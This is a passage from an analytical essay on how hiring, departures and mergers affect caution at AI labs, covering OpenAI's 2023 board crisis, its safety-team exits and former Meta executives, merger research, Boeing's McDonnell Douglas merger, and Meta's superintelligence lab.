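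Money explains the near-unanimity better. Employees were about to sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $86 billion. Fortune (2023) judged the sale almost certain to fail unless Altman returned, but South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that he would. Employees usually earn their stock over several years, so the early ones probably had the most to lose.

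Loyalty may have mattered too. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the letter accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". An employee could resent a sudden, poorly explained dismissal without wanting the company to release its models faster. The following year, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* still described most employees as seemingly content under Altman.

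Employees also faced peer pressure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, had helped to remove Altman, but he apologized and signed after staff pressed him all weekend to change sides. Most employees had far less standing than he did, and once nearly everyone had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out as one of the few who had opposed Altman. Late signatures like these are less like votes in a secret ballot than like the switches in the naming game, where people copied a name because others were using it.

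Even the threat to quit may not have been sincere. Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees, but they thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and some later admitted that the letter was a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays a Business Insider report.

This makes the letter poor evidence of what employees thought about caution. It still affected how cautious OpenAI could be, because Altman returned and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Any later board that considered dismissing him would have to expect the same threat.

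### The safety researchers who left in 2024

Only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April (interviewed in Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Sutskever and Leike, who led the team working on control of superhuman AI, resigned in May. Schulman and at least seven other researchers followed.

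Palazzolo reported at the time that Leike said OpenAI had given the team too few resources and too little authority to act as a check on the researchers building the models. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into the main research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took a more favorable view of the change than most critics did. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may well catch problems earlier, but may also find it harder to tell those people to stop.

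If a company of 770 people with an average caution score of 0.55 loses 14 who each score 0.95, its average falls by less than 0.01. The departures mattered because much of these people's work was objecting to danger. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. He had left four months before the interview, so his account of the later departures is partly guesswork. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial.

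Kokotajlo gave an explanation similar to the dilution story, saying that majority opinion and people's incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a company. But he joined in 2022 and Leike in early 2021, so OpenAI's hiring after the Anthropic split also brought in some of its most cautious employees. Both men, like Sutskever, left before the company's best-known recruits from Meta arrived, so those executives did not cause their departures.

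### A fifth of the staff

The estimate that about 630 former Meta employees made up a fifth of OpenAI's staff comes from *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*, an October 2025 article by Kalley Huang, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information. It opens with Fidji Simo's first all-hands meeting as chief executive of applications, held that summer. Simo had spent a decade at Meta and risen to run Facebook. She acknowledged that many of her listeners shared this background and said she had no interest in repeating it. Two employees who described the meeting said not everyone felt reassured.

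Former Meta employees had influence out of proportion to their numbers because some held senior posts. Simo ran OpenAI's products and business and was in effect its second-in-command. Vijaye Raji was chief technology officer of applications, Kate Rouch was chief marketing officer, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela ran recruiting.

Simo and Raji had both spent years away from Meta before joining OpenAI, though, and could have picked up other habits. Simo had run the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Raji had founded Statsig, which sells software for comparing versions of a product on real users. He joined OpenAI when it bought the startup for about $1.1 billion in stock, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). But Raji had modeled Statsig's tools on ones that Facebook engineers used, so OpenAI acquired some of Facebook's working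 methods with the company.

Employees had begun to worry before either of them arrived. The Information's article, which Parekh quotes at length, describes a survey that an employee-led task force circulated in early 2025, as staff grumbled about how many people OpenAI was hiring from Meta. The task force at first asked whether the culture was becoming too much like Meta's, then broadened the survey to big technology firms in general. It asked employees whether they had worked at such a firm, what had been good and bad about its culture, and whether OpenAI was recreating any of it.

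This design was sensible in one respect, since it let former big-tech employees report what they had liked as well as what they had disliked. They are also best able to recognize an old employer's habits. But asking people about a resemblance makes them more likely to find one, and employees who were already annoyed had prompted this survey. The answers have not become public. The survey is good evidence that some staff were uneasy about the recruits, but it provides no evidence that the recruits had changed anything.

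An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company hires for "diverse perspectives" and welcomes "open debate." The reporters offered a stronger defense, noting that few people have built products on the scale of Facebook or Instagram and that Meta employs roughly 75,000 people, so a startup as large as OpenAI could hardly avoid hiring some former Meta staff. That explains the size of the group well, but only if OpenAI had already decided to build products on that scale. In that case, the recruits were there to carry out a plan that Altman and others had made.

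### Weil's memo

Kevin Weil, who had led product development at Instagram and Twitter, became OpenAI's chief product officer in the summer of 2024. He was known at Meta for writing long memos, and he sent one to his new colleagues shortly after joining. He wanted ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users and to pass the "toothbrush test", meaning that people should use it every day. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other executives objected. According to a former employee, they thought OpenAI should build a product good enough to attract users instead of making the number of users its goal.

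The memo is among the best evidence of carryover in OpenAI's case because it is a specific document, written by a named recruit in a recognizable Meta style. Its contents are less distinctive, since Larry Page of Google came up with the toothbrush test and almost any consumer technology company would like a billion users. Murati's objection, at least as the former employee described it, was about product strategy. There is no sign that she thought the target would make a dangerous model more likely.

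Palazzolo and Huang reported in *A Flurry of Leadership Departures at OpenAI; Meta Flexes Its Advantage* that Murati left that September, on the same day as chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, who led the refining of models after their initial training. The growth target outlasted both Murati and Weil. Weil moved to a project on AI for science and then left in April 2026. Raji told Business Standard that by October OpenAI's products were reaching more than 1.2 billion people a week.

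### Sora

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI released the Sora app, which let people generate short videos and share them on a feed. It quickly reached the top of the app charts. Some employees doubted that OpenAI should be making such an app, and others feared that the company wasn't ready for the problems of a social network, especially moderating comments and messages.

Altman answered them on Slack. According to one employee, he conceded that Sora did not necessarily bring OpenAI closer to superintelligence, but said that people would still want lighthearted entertainment after superintelligence arrived. The Information's reporters noticed that Meta was making nearly the same argument to AI researchers it hoped to recruit. Meta had also released Vibes, a similar video feed, a few days before Sora. These similarities need not have come from an exchange of staff, since companies that compete for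 the same users often copy each other. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, had joined OpenAI after a doctorate at Berkeley and had worked at Meta only as a research intern.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its most Facebook-like product. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the app was using a lot of computing power at a time when every frontier lab was short of it. The announcement followed a message the week before from Simo, a former head of Facebook, who told employees to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and other work that makes people more productive, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

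OpenAI decided to close Sora, as the employees who disliked it had wanted, but its reasons had little to do with their fears about moderation. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was refocusing on business customers and coding ahead of a possible stock offering, and that some staff had been surprised at how many resources Sora received. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the closing date for the app and September 24 for the service that let other companies build on it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026), Peebles and Weil both announced their departures on April 17. Neither is known to have left over safety.

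### Advertising

In May 2024 Altman seemed firmly against advertising in ChatGPT, calling ads a "last resort" and "uniquely unsettling" when combined with AI. By October 2025 he found them "somewhat distasteful but not a nonstarter" and praised Instagram's ads, which he said had shown him things he didn't know he wanted. Around the same time, Simo told a companywide meeting that OpenAI was looking at how advertising might benefit users.

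Several recruits from Meta arrived between Altman's two remarks and could have changed his mind. But Altman had chosen Simo, who had experience building advertising businesses at Facebook and Instacart, and he may have hired her because he was already warming to advertising. The research on executives' styles has the same weakness, since a company may choose an executive who suits a change it already favors.

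Other employees also argued for ads. Some cited OpenAI's focus groups, in which some users already believed that ChatGPT ran ads and that sponsors could pay for better placement in its answers. Presumably these employees reasoned that the company had already lost some of the trust it would lose by running ads. It would have been just as reasonable to conclude that OpenAI should promise prominently never to run them.

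Ads appeared in ChatGPT in February 2026, and Zoë Hitzig resigned over them. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that her essay in The New York Times was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

Hitzig worried about advertising that drew on what people had told ChatGPT. She did not object to all advertising, since models are expensive to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* summarizes her essay as warning that users had confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and that an advertising business built on these confessions could manipulate them. She did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about this. Her comparison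 with Facebook was about how a company behaves once it depends on ads, and a lab that had never hired anyone from Meta could behave the same way.

The business grew quickly anyway. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI says ads help it offer a free version of ChatGPT, and Raji made the same argument in October. But spread over more than a billion weekly users, the revenue came to less than a dollar per user per year, so advertising probably pays for only a small part of the free version for now.

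Some of the technology is close to what Hitzig feared. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a custom language model infers what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction for the space. Inferring that someone is shopping for a sofa is fairly harmless, but Hitzig was concerned about more intimate subjects, and about whether OpenAI would keep any limits it set once they began to cost it money.

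### Which executives remain

Rouch and Simo, former Meta employees in top posts at OpenAI, stepped back for health reasons. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that Gary Briggs, a former chief marketing officer of Meta, filled in for Rouch. The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* found no indication of a dispute behind Simo's exit.

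| Executive | Main post at OpenAI | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | chief executive of applications | on leave from April, part-time adviser since July | The Next Web |
| Vijaye Raji | chief technology officer of applications | still in the post in October | Business Standard |
| Kate Rouch | chief marketing officer | stepped down in April | Axios |
| Kevin Weil | chief product officer, later head of the science project | left in April | Bloomberg |

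OpenAI has hired other former Meta employees. In February 2026 it appointed Arvind KC as chief people officer, and OpenAI's *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* (2026) lists Meta, Roblox, Google and Palantir among his earlier employers. Nobody has published a new count of former Meta employees at OpenAI. If the number had stayed at 630 while the staff grew to about 4,500, their share would have fallen to 14 percent.

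The push for users and revenue did not weaken after Simo and Weil left, which suggests that it did not depend on them. Brockman, the co-founder whose memo made revenue the company's guiding measure, took over product strategy when Simo went on leave, and advertising kept expanding. This evidence is far from conclusive, because Raji was still there and a business with tens of thousands of customers is hard to close whoever started it. Even so, the founders were plainly willing to pursue growth without Simo.

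### Privacy and catastrophe

The arguments over Weil's memo, Sora and ads were about product quality, moderation, privacy and manipulation, whereas Kokotajlo and Leike feared that OpenAI would build a system it could not control. A company can be careless with personal data and still test thoroughly whether its models could help build biological weapons, or the other way round. Evidence that OpenAI has come to resemble Meta in its products is therefore of little use in judging how it handles catastrophic risk.

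Two recruits who had worked at Meta went to work on catastrophic risk at OpenAI. One was Irina Kofman, who had managed generative AI products at Meta. She joined OpenAI in August 2024 to lead strategic initiatives and was to focus first on safety and preparedness, according to Ding, a reporter for the technology site BTW. Goldman's article on the exodus mentions her appointment as part of OpenAI's shift toward commercial work.

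Quiñonero Candela fits the stereotype even less. At Facebook he worked on machine learning for ads and the news feed, then led the responsible AI team. Hao, who interviewed him for a 2021 article, described how the team came to concentrate on bias in algorithms, while misinformation, a problem more closely tied to Facebook's growth, was mostly outside its work. He had seen from the inside how a company can fund responsible AI and still keep it away from the most awkward questions. He then worked on responsible AI at LinkedIn. According to his biography in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), he was OpenAI's head of preparedness, spent three months as an intern coding AI for healthcare, and then took over recruiting. This put someone who had worked on catastrophic risk in charge of hiring, including any recruits from Meta.

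His move also left the preparedness post empty. OpenAI had reassigned an earlier head, Aleksander Mądry, in mid-2024, and Lilian Weng, who shared the responsibility with Quiñonero Candela for a time, had left. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI still had no dedicated permanent head of preparedness and was offering $550,000 a year plus stock to fill the job. Dylan Scandinaro of Anthropic took it two months later. The long vacancy is more worrying than where anyone who held the post had worked before.

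Competition for resources connects the two kinds of dispute. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* describes researchers who doubted the future of long-term work at OpenAI because their projects struggled to compete with ChatGPT for computing power and approvals. A product team that never thinks about catastrophe can slow safety research by using the same chips. Altman's attention is also limited. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that on the day he told staff Sora would close, he also gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital and building data centers.

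David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's reports on the risks of its most advanced models, resigned in the fall of 2026. Perfil's *Renunció un referente de seguridad de OpenAI y cuestionó el rumbo* (2026) reports his warning that the industry must change its approach to safety as its systems become more capable. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he joined in the first months after ChatGPT's release, in the same hiring wave as the product managers and sales staff.

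## What merger research says about absorbed teams

Vijaye Raji joined OpenAI with the staff of his startup, Statsig, who already worked for him and knew how to work together. Researchers have studied teams in this position for decades, in startup acquisitions, mergers of large companies and laboratory experiments, but hardly any of them measured caution. The most famous claim that a merger made a company careless is about the aircraft maker Boeing, and it comes mainly from journalists and former employees.

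### Why a team that arrives together is slow to change

A recruit who arrives alone has to learn the jargon, the unwritten rules and whose opinion counts from new colleagues, but a team that arrives together depends on those colleagues far less.

An absorbed team usually keeps its leader, who still assigns the work, judges it and passes on what senior managers want. If the lab requires two weeks of testing before a launch and the leader treats that as a formality, the team probably will too. The team also keeps its shorthand. When someone says a model is "ready", teammates know from experience how much checking that implies, while outsiders may assume it has had more checking or less.

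Members also keep their sense of who is competent. They remember whose warnings turned out to be right, and a safety reviewer from the buyer has no such record with them. The buyer, meanwhile, can't easily tell which members are competent. Daniel Kim explains in *Predictable Exodus* (2019) that an outsider sees what a startup's staff produced together, but not how much each person contributed. New managers may therefore rely on the team's leader to tell them whom to trust.

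Breaking up the team would probably speed up socialization but could destroy some of what the buyer paid for. Kim cites research on inventors whose long-run productivity fell after a collaborator died young.

### An experiment with office pictures

Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), built miniature firms to see what a merger does to a team's shorthand. Each firm was a pair of students from Caltech or Carnegie Mellon, and both students had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round the experimenter showed one student, the manager, eight of the pictures in a particular order. The manager described them, and the other student, the employee, had to pick out the same eight in the same order. The students swapped roles after every round. Each of them earned

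$1 − t / 300

where t is the time in seconds, to the nearest ten. A round of 250 seconds paid each student 17 cents, and a round of 50 seconds paid 83 cents.

The first descriptions were long. One pair first described a picture as two men in ties and a woman with short blond hair, all looking at charts on computers. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Two students named a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who was teaching them both.

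After 20 rounds, Weber and Camerer merged two pairs. A student from one pair became the permanent manager, and that student's old partner and one student from the other pair became the employees. The manager then described the pictures to both employees at once for 10 more rounds. The researchers ran 11 of these mergers.

| Stage | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 |
| Tenth round | 95 |
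| Last round before the merger | 48 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 |

All 11 firms slowed down at first. Five groups that had three members from the start were about as fast as the pairs, so the extra person was not the reason. The manager's old partner slowed down too, taking 114 seconds in the first round after the merger, compared with 146 for the newcomer. A partner who already knew what "Uday Rao" meant had to wait while the manager found another way to describe the picture. By the fourth round, the two employees were equally fast.

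The students had not expected this much trouble. Before the merger, they saw both pairs' past times and guessed how long the merged firm would take. The average guess was 69 seconds, but the actual average over the ten rounds was 86. Of the 43 guesses, 33 were too low. The students had a reason to guess carefully, because anyone who ended up outside the merged firm could win $10 for an accurate guess.

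They also blamed one another. Employees who joined from the acquired pair rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. The manager's old partner rated the manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, even while recognizing that the newcomer had a harder job. One newcomer angrily told the manager to stop describing people's clothes and say how many people were in the picture.

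An AI lab could easily have the same problem with words about risk. Two teams may both call a model "low risk" when one means it can't help anyone build a weapon and the other means it won't embarrass the company. In the experiment, everyone wanted to find the same pictures, so the trouble came from misunderstanding. Managers at a lab could mistake a similar misunderstanding for recklessness or timidity.

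But misunderstandings of this kind can clear up quickly. The merged firms nearly caught up with the old pairs within ten rounds, which took about a quarter of an hour. A real disagreement about how much danger is acceptable would probably last longer. Weber and Camerer acknowledge that agreeing on names for pictures is a huge simplification of culture, and that they left out conflicts of interest.

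### Four ways an acquired team can end up

In 1988 the management scholars Afsaneh Nahavandi and Ali Malekzadeh took a theory of how minorities adjust to a larger society and applied it to mergers. They argued that how acquired employees prefer to adjust depends on how much they want to keep their own culture and how attractive they find the buyer's. Together, these two factors give four possible outcomes.

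| Outcome | Keep their own culture? | Attracted to the buyer's? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | yes | yes | Statsig kept its own customers while Raji became a senior executive at OpenAI |
| Assimilation | no | yes | OpenAI bought the small startup Global Illumination in 2023 and put its team to work on products such as ChatGPT |
| Separation | yes | no | after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it stayed in London under its own leaders for years |
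| Deculturation | no | no | an invented startup loses its founder, and the buyer scatters the engineers among teams they don't respect |

The real examples fit only roughly, because the public knows how the companies organized these teams but not what most of their members wanted.

Nahavandi and Malekzadeh expected a buyer's preferred way of combining the firms to depend on whether it tolerates more than one culture and whether the two firms are in related businesses. In a related business, a tolerant buyer would prefer integration and an intolerant one assimilation. In an unrelated business, a tolerant buyer would leave the acquired firm alone, while an intolerant one may cause deculturation. They predicted the most stress where the buyer and the acquired firm want different outcomes. An AI lab that buys an AI startup is in a related business, so a team that hopes for independence is unlikely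 to get it unless it negotiates for it.

Each outcome would affect caution differently. Under assimilation, the buyer's norms survive, good or bad. Integration gives the team a chance to change the buyer, and separation leaves two standards of caution in one company. Deculturation could be the most dangerous, because people who no longer share any norms may simply do whatever earns a promotion. These are deductions from a theory, though, and Nahavandi and Malekzadeh proposed the four outcomes without testing them.

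### Whether cultural differences hurt

Günter Stahl and Andreas Voigt combined the results of 46 studies, covering 10,710 mergers and acquisitions, in *Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?* (2008). They looked at how well the two workforces came together, whether the firms achieved the gains they had merged for, and what happened to shareholder value. Cultural differences affected these outcomes differently, sometimes in opposite ways. The effects also varied with the kind of cultural difference and how closely related the two businesses were.

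*Sociocultural Integration in Mergers and Acquisitions*, a later review by Stahl, Angwin and colleagues (2013), helps explain why. People who share norms trust one another more easily, and trust makes them more willing to pass on what they know, so differences can make cooperation harder. But two firms that do everything the same way have little to teach each other, so a moderate difference may be best for learning. Obvious differences can also prepare people for trouble that might surprise them if the firms looked alike.

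A cautious lab and a startup obsessed with growth might make more money after merging, even if their staff get on badly. Two merged teams of safety researchers might work well together but overlook the same danger. A rise in shareholder value would not show whether either merger had made the technology safer, since investors may welcome a faster release.

More recent evidence is less favorable to differences between companies. *Meta-analyses of culture’s consequences for acquisition performance* (Rottig, 2017) combined 24 samples covering 5,496 acquisitions and found that differences in organizational culture were consistently associated with worse performance, while differences in national culture had mixed effects. The organizational result is more relevant to AI labs because both sides of a deal often work in the same city.

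Weber and Camerer point out a weakness in many of the underlying studies. Researchers often ask employees after a merger how similar the firms were before it. People in a successful merger may remember more similarity than there was, and those who disliked the merger enough to leave don't fill in the questionnaire.

### Autonomy or coordination

*Organizing for Innovation* (2006), by Phanish Puranam, Harbir Singh and Maurizio Zollo, examines how closely a buyer should absorb a small technology firm. Leaving the firm alone makes it harder for the two companies to coordinate their work, but folding it into the buyer's organization may disrupt the people whose inventions the buyer wanted.

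Puranam and colleagues measured the hazard of a new product, roughly the chance that a firm would launch its next product in a given period. Absorbing a firm into the buyer's organization (structural integration) lowered this chance if the firm had not launched a product before the sale. It also lowered the chance for all acquired firms immediately after the sale. The harm disappeared once firms were past these stages. Quick absorption is therefore most likely to harm research startups with no product, like several that AI labs have wanted to buy.

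Fewer launches don't necessarily mean more caution, though. If a lab absorbs a team and then releases its next model late, it may be testing the model more carefully, or its staff may still be working out who reports to whom.

The trade-off also applies to safety habits. A careful team that stays separate can protect its standards, but the lab's other engineers may never see how the team works. If the lab absorbs the team, its members can influence more people but also face more pressure to relax their standards. Keeping a careless team separate might limit the damage, provided someone outside the team can stop its releases.

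In *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (2009), Puranam, Singh and Saikat Chaudhuri argue that buyers have more reason to absorb a firm when the two sides' work depends on each other, but less need to when they already have common ground. AI researchers read the same papers and use many of the same tools, so they may be able to coordinate without sharing a boss, though they may still disagree about acceptable risk.

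*Acqui-hires*, a study of how buyers deploy the people they acquire, reports that buyers tended to keep a team together and give its founder a high-status position when the team's know-how was disruptive. Founders were more likely to leave early when the buyer absorbed the team in a way that didn't suit its know-how. The teams most likely to stay together may therefore be the ones whose ideas differ most from the buyer's.

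### Who stays after the sale

A team can't keep its norms for long, or teach them to anyone else, if most of its members leave. Kim's *Predictable Exodus* compares acquired workers with regular hires using American census records, which cover nearly all private jobs. The final sample had about 3,700 high-tech startups less than ten years old that were sold between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires.

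Kim used coarsened exact matching because startup workers might be younger or better paid than other recruits, which would distort a simple comparison. The method sorts people into broad groups and compares only those in the same group. Kim matched each acquired worker with a recruit of the same gender and similar age and earnings who joined the same buyer in the same year. Both had held an earlier job. The records did not show what work each person did, so an engineer could have been matched with a sales manager.

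In the first year after the acquisition, 34 percent of acquired workers left, compared with 12 percent of regular hires. The gap was larger among high earners and narrowed over time. Kim excluded founders, the earliest employees, and the roughly 10 percent of acquired workers who did not stay at the buyer for at least two quarters, so the full loss of staff was probably greater.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their new employer, while most startup employees learn about an acquisition after the founders and investors have agreed to it. In 2005 Yahoo bought Dialpad, an internet-calling startup with 40 employees. Nearly all of them moved to Yahoo, but more than 70 percent left within three years, even though they had financial reasons to stay. Those who left disliked the bureaucracy.

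To test this explanation more widely, Kim looked at people who had left the startups before any sale. If many of them had gone to other young companies, their remaining colleagues probably liked startups too. Those colleagues were more likely to leave after a sale, especially when the buyer's former employees had less often moved to startups. The records don't show whether workers resigned or were dismissed. But acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as regular hires who left, which makes mass dismissals a less likely explanation.

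Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to study two decades of purchases of venture-backed companies. They matched acquired employees with people whom the same buyer hired directly in the same year, and similarly found that the acquired employees left at a much higher rate. The gap grew with rank and was larger for people with advanced degrees. Departures were most common in important executive, technical, business development and sales jobs.

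In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Toby Stuart says the researchers matched acquired developers with "twins", similar developers whom the same buyer had hired in the usual way. For an acquired developer with a degree from a top computer science department and 12 years' experience, they looked for a regular hire with a similar background. Stuart gives two likely reasons why acquired employees left. People who chose a startup may not suit a large company, and the sale may have paid them enough to leave. The money could also make it easier to resign on principle, or to start another company.

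These rates may overstate departures after deals in which the buyer mainly wants the people. *Predictable Exodus* cites a sample of roughly 100 acqui-hires between 2009 and 2013, in which about 90 percent of the engineers stayed for at least a year. That is close to the rate for Kim's regular hires. The sample is small and has no matched comparison group, but it suggests that buyers can keep a team for a year if they want its members enough. Part of the reason may be stock that employees receive only if they stay.

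The version Kim published in 2024, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, reports that turnover among acquired workers was closer to that of regular hires when the workers had spent longer at the startup, when its founders stayed, and when the buyer kept it structurally separate. This doesn't prove that separation makes people stay, because a buyer may be more willing to leave a team alone if it is already content.

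Departures could bring an acquired team closer to the buyer's norms, because the people who fit in worst with the buyer have the most reason to leave. If those who leave are senior, the team also loses the people best able to defend its old habits.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

In August 1997 Boeing completed its purchase of McDonnell Douglas, a rival whose military business was strong but whose airliner business was failing. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and second-in-command. Employees joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. According to a popular account, told by the journalist Peter Robison in *Flying Blind* (2021), the newcomers helped replace a culture of careful engineering with one of cost-cutting, which eventually led to the 737 MAX disasters. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019,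 killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused flight-control software to push their noses down repeatedly.

Some of the best evidence for this account comes from Stonecipher, who told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture so that it would run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001, which put its leaders far from the engineers who designed its airliners. Many of those engineers had gone on strike the year before, partly because they felt management no longer respected them. In 2020, investigators for a US House committee found that pressure over costs and deadlines had affected the MAX, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from regulators and pilots.

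The investigators' findings are strong evidence that Boeing had a problem by the 2010s but weak evidence that it came from McDonnell Douglas. Stonecipher left in 2005, six years before Boeing launched the MAX and 13 years before the first crash. James McNerney, who ran Boeing at the launch, had come from 3M and General Electric (GE). Dennis Muilenburg, who ran it at the time of the crashes, had spent his whole career at Boeing. Stonecipher had also worked at GE for many years, so any habits he brought to Boeing may have come from GE.

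Competition is another explanation. In 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order hundreds of fuel-efficient jets from Airbus. Boeing responded by updating the 737, which was quicker than designing a new airliner, and tried to spare customers the cost of training pilots in simulators. Boeing would have faced much the same pressure without the merger. The Federal Aviation Administration had also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on their own company's aircraft.

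The old Boeing may not have been as careful as people remember, either. Two 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, killed 157 people, and investigators eventually concluded that the rudders had probably moved the wrong way. Boeing had disputed that explanation of the 1994 crash for years. McDonnell Douglas also had a history of trouble, including a DC-10 that crashed near Paris in 1974 after a cargo door with a known weakness came open.

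Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas fits the authority mechanism better than the idea that norms spread from one workforce to another. Most McDonnell Douglas employees worked on military aircraft and had little to do with the 737. A few of its executives gained power over the whole company, and at least one of them openly tried to change its priorities. But Boeing's leaders had chosen to give Stonecipher that power, perhaps because they wanted the same changes. The merger probably sped up a shift toward financial goals that had other causes too. Blaming it for the MAX crashes goes well beyond the evidence, because we can't observe how Boeing would have changed without the merger, and fatal crashes are too rare to compare before and after.

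### What to expect from an absorbed AI team

After a lab absorbs a whole team, some of the first arguments over launches will probably be misunderstandings. Both sides are likely to have expected an easier time and to question each other's competence. Complaints from the first months are therefore poor evidence that the newcomers are reckless or that the existing staff are timid. If the two sides still disagree a year later, when they know each other's vocabulary, the cause is more likely to be a difference in norms.

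A team that stays separate should keep more of its people and habits but have less effect on everyone else. If the lab absorbs it more closely, both the team and its new colleagues should change more, as happened when brokerages merged and advisers began working beside people with records of misconduct. Whether the team's leader gains power over launches may matter more than how closely the team is absorbed. As members leave, those who remain should move closer to the lab's norms, though many may not leave until they have received their stock.

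Some of this research probably does not apply to a group of a few dozen researchers. The meta-analyses mostly concern the success of whole companies, and thirty people can hardly move the share price of one as large as Google. Boeing's experience involved factories, a regulator and two decades of management decisions. A small team may also not fit just one of the four outcomes, since ten members could adopt the lab's ways while ten keep to themselves and the rest leave.

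The departure rates come from startups of a more suitable size, averaging about 62 acquired workers each in Kim's final sample. But the sale surprised most of those workers, whereas an AI lab may court each researcher it wants. Even if the 34 percent rate applied, it would predict little about any one team. In a group of 30, it means about ten departures in the first year, and anything from five to 15 would be unsurprising if people decided independently. But teammates don't decide independently, so the number could be close to zero while the leader stays and rise to 20 if the leader leaves.

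## Two groups in one company: Meta and Google

Meta and Google each had an established AI research lab when a second group arrived with its own leaders. The new group at Meta took charge within weeks. Google's was DeepMind, an acquired team that spent years trying to limit what Google could do with its work.

### Meta's second lab

Meta's older lab was Yann LeCun's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). A separate group built Llama, a family of language models that anyone could download. Llama 4 disappointed outsiders when it came out in April 2025. LeCun had little to do with it, so he could speak frankly about what went wrong. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he later admitted to the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief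 executive, then lost confidence in everyone involved.

Zuckerberg asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, the young head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reports that Wang replied with a long memo recommending a small group of very talented people and a willingness to start from scratch. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49 percent stake in Scale and made Wang Meta's first chief AI officer. In an announcement that Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg put FAIR, the product teams and a new lab for the next generation of models into a new division under Wang called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

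Of the first 11 researchers in Meta's superintelligence division, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware startup (Jackson, 2025, *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*). Ten of them came from labs that had published rules for catastrophic risks before Meta did. Those ten may have brought some of their former labs' caution with them, or been glad to leave it behind.

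The core group, TBD Lab, worked next to Zuckerberg's desk in an area that required a special badge, according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. Its members differed from FAIR's in former employer, start date, pay and access to the chief executive. Because these differences all divided the same two groups, they met the conditions for a strong faultline.

### Pay, titles and early exits

Meta offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*, summarizing Business Insider's reporting, says the offers seem to have caused tension with longtime employees. In August 2025 Meta reorganized its AI teams for the fourth time in six months. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* reports that a Meta research scientist joked on X that one more reorganization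 would fix everything.

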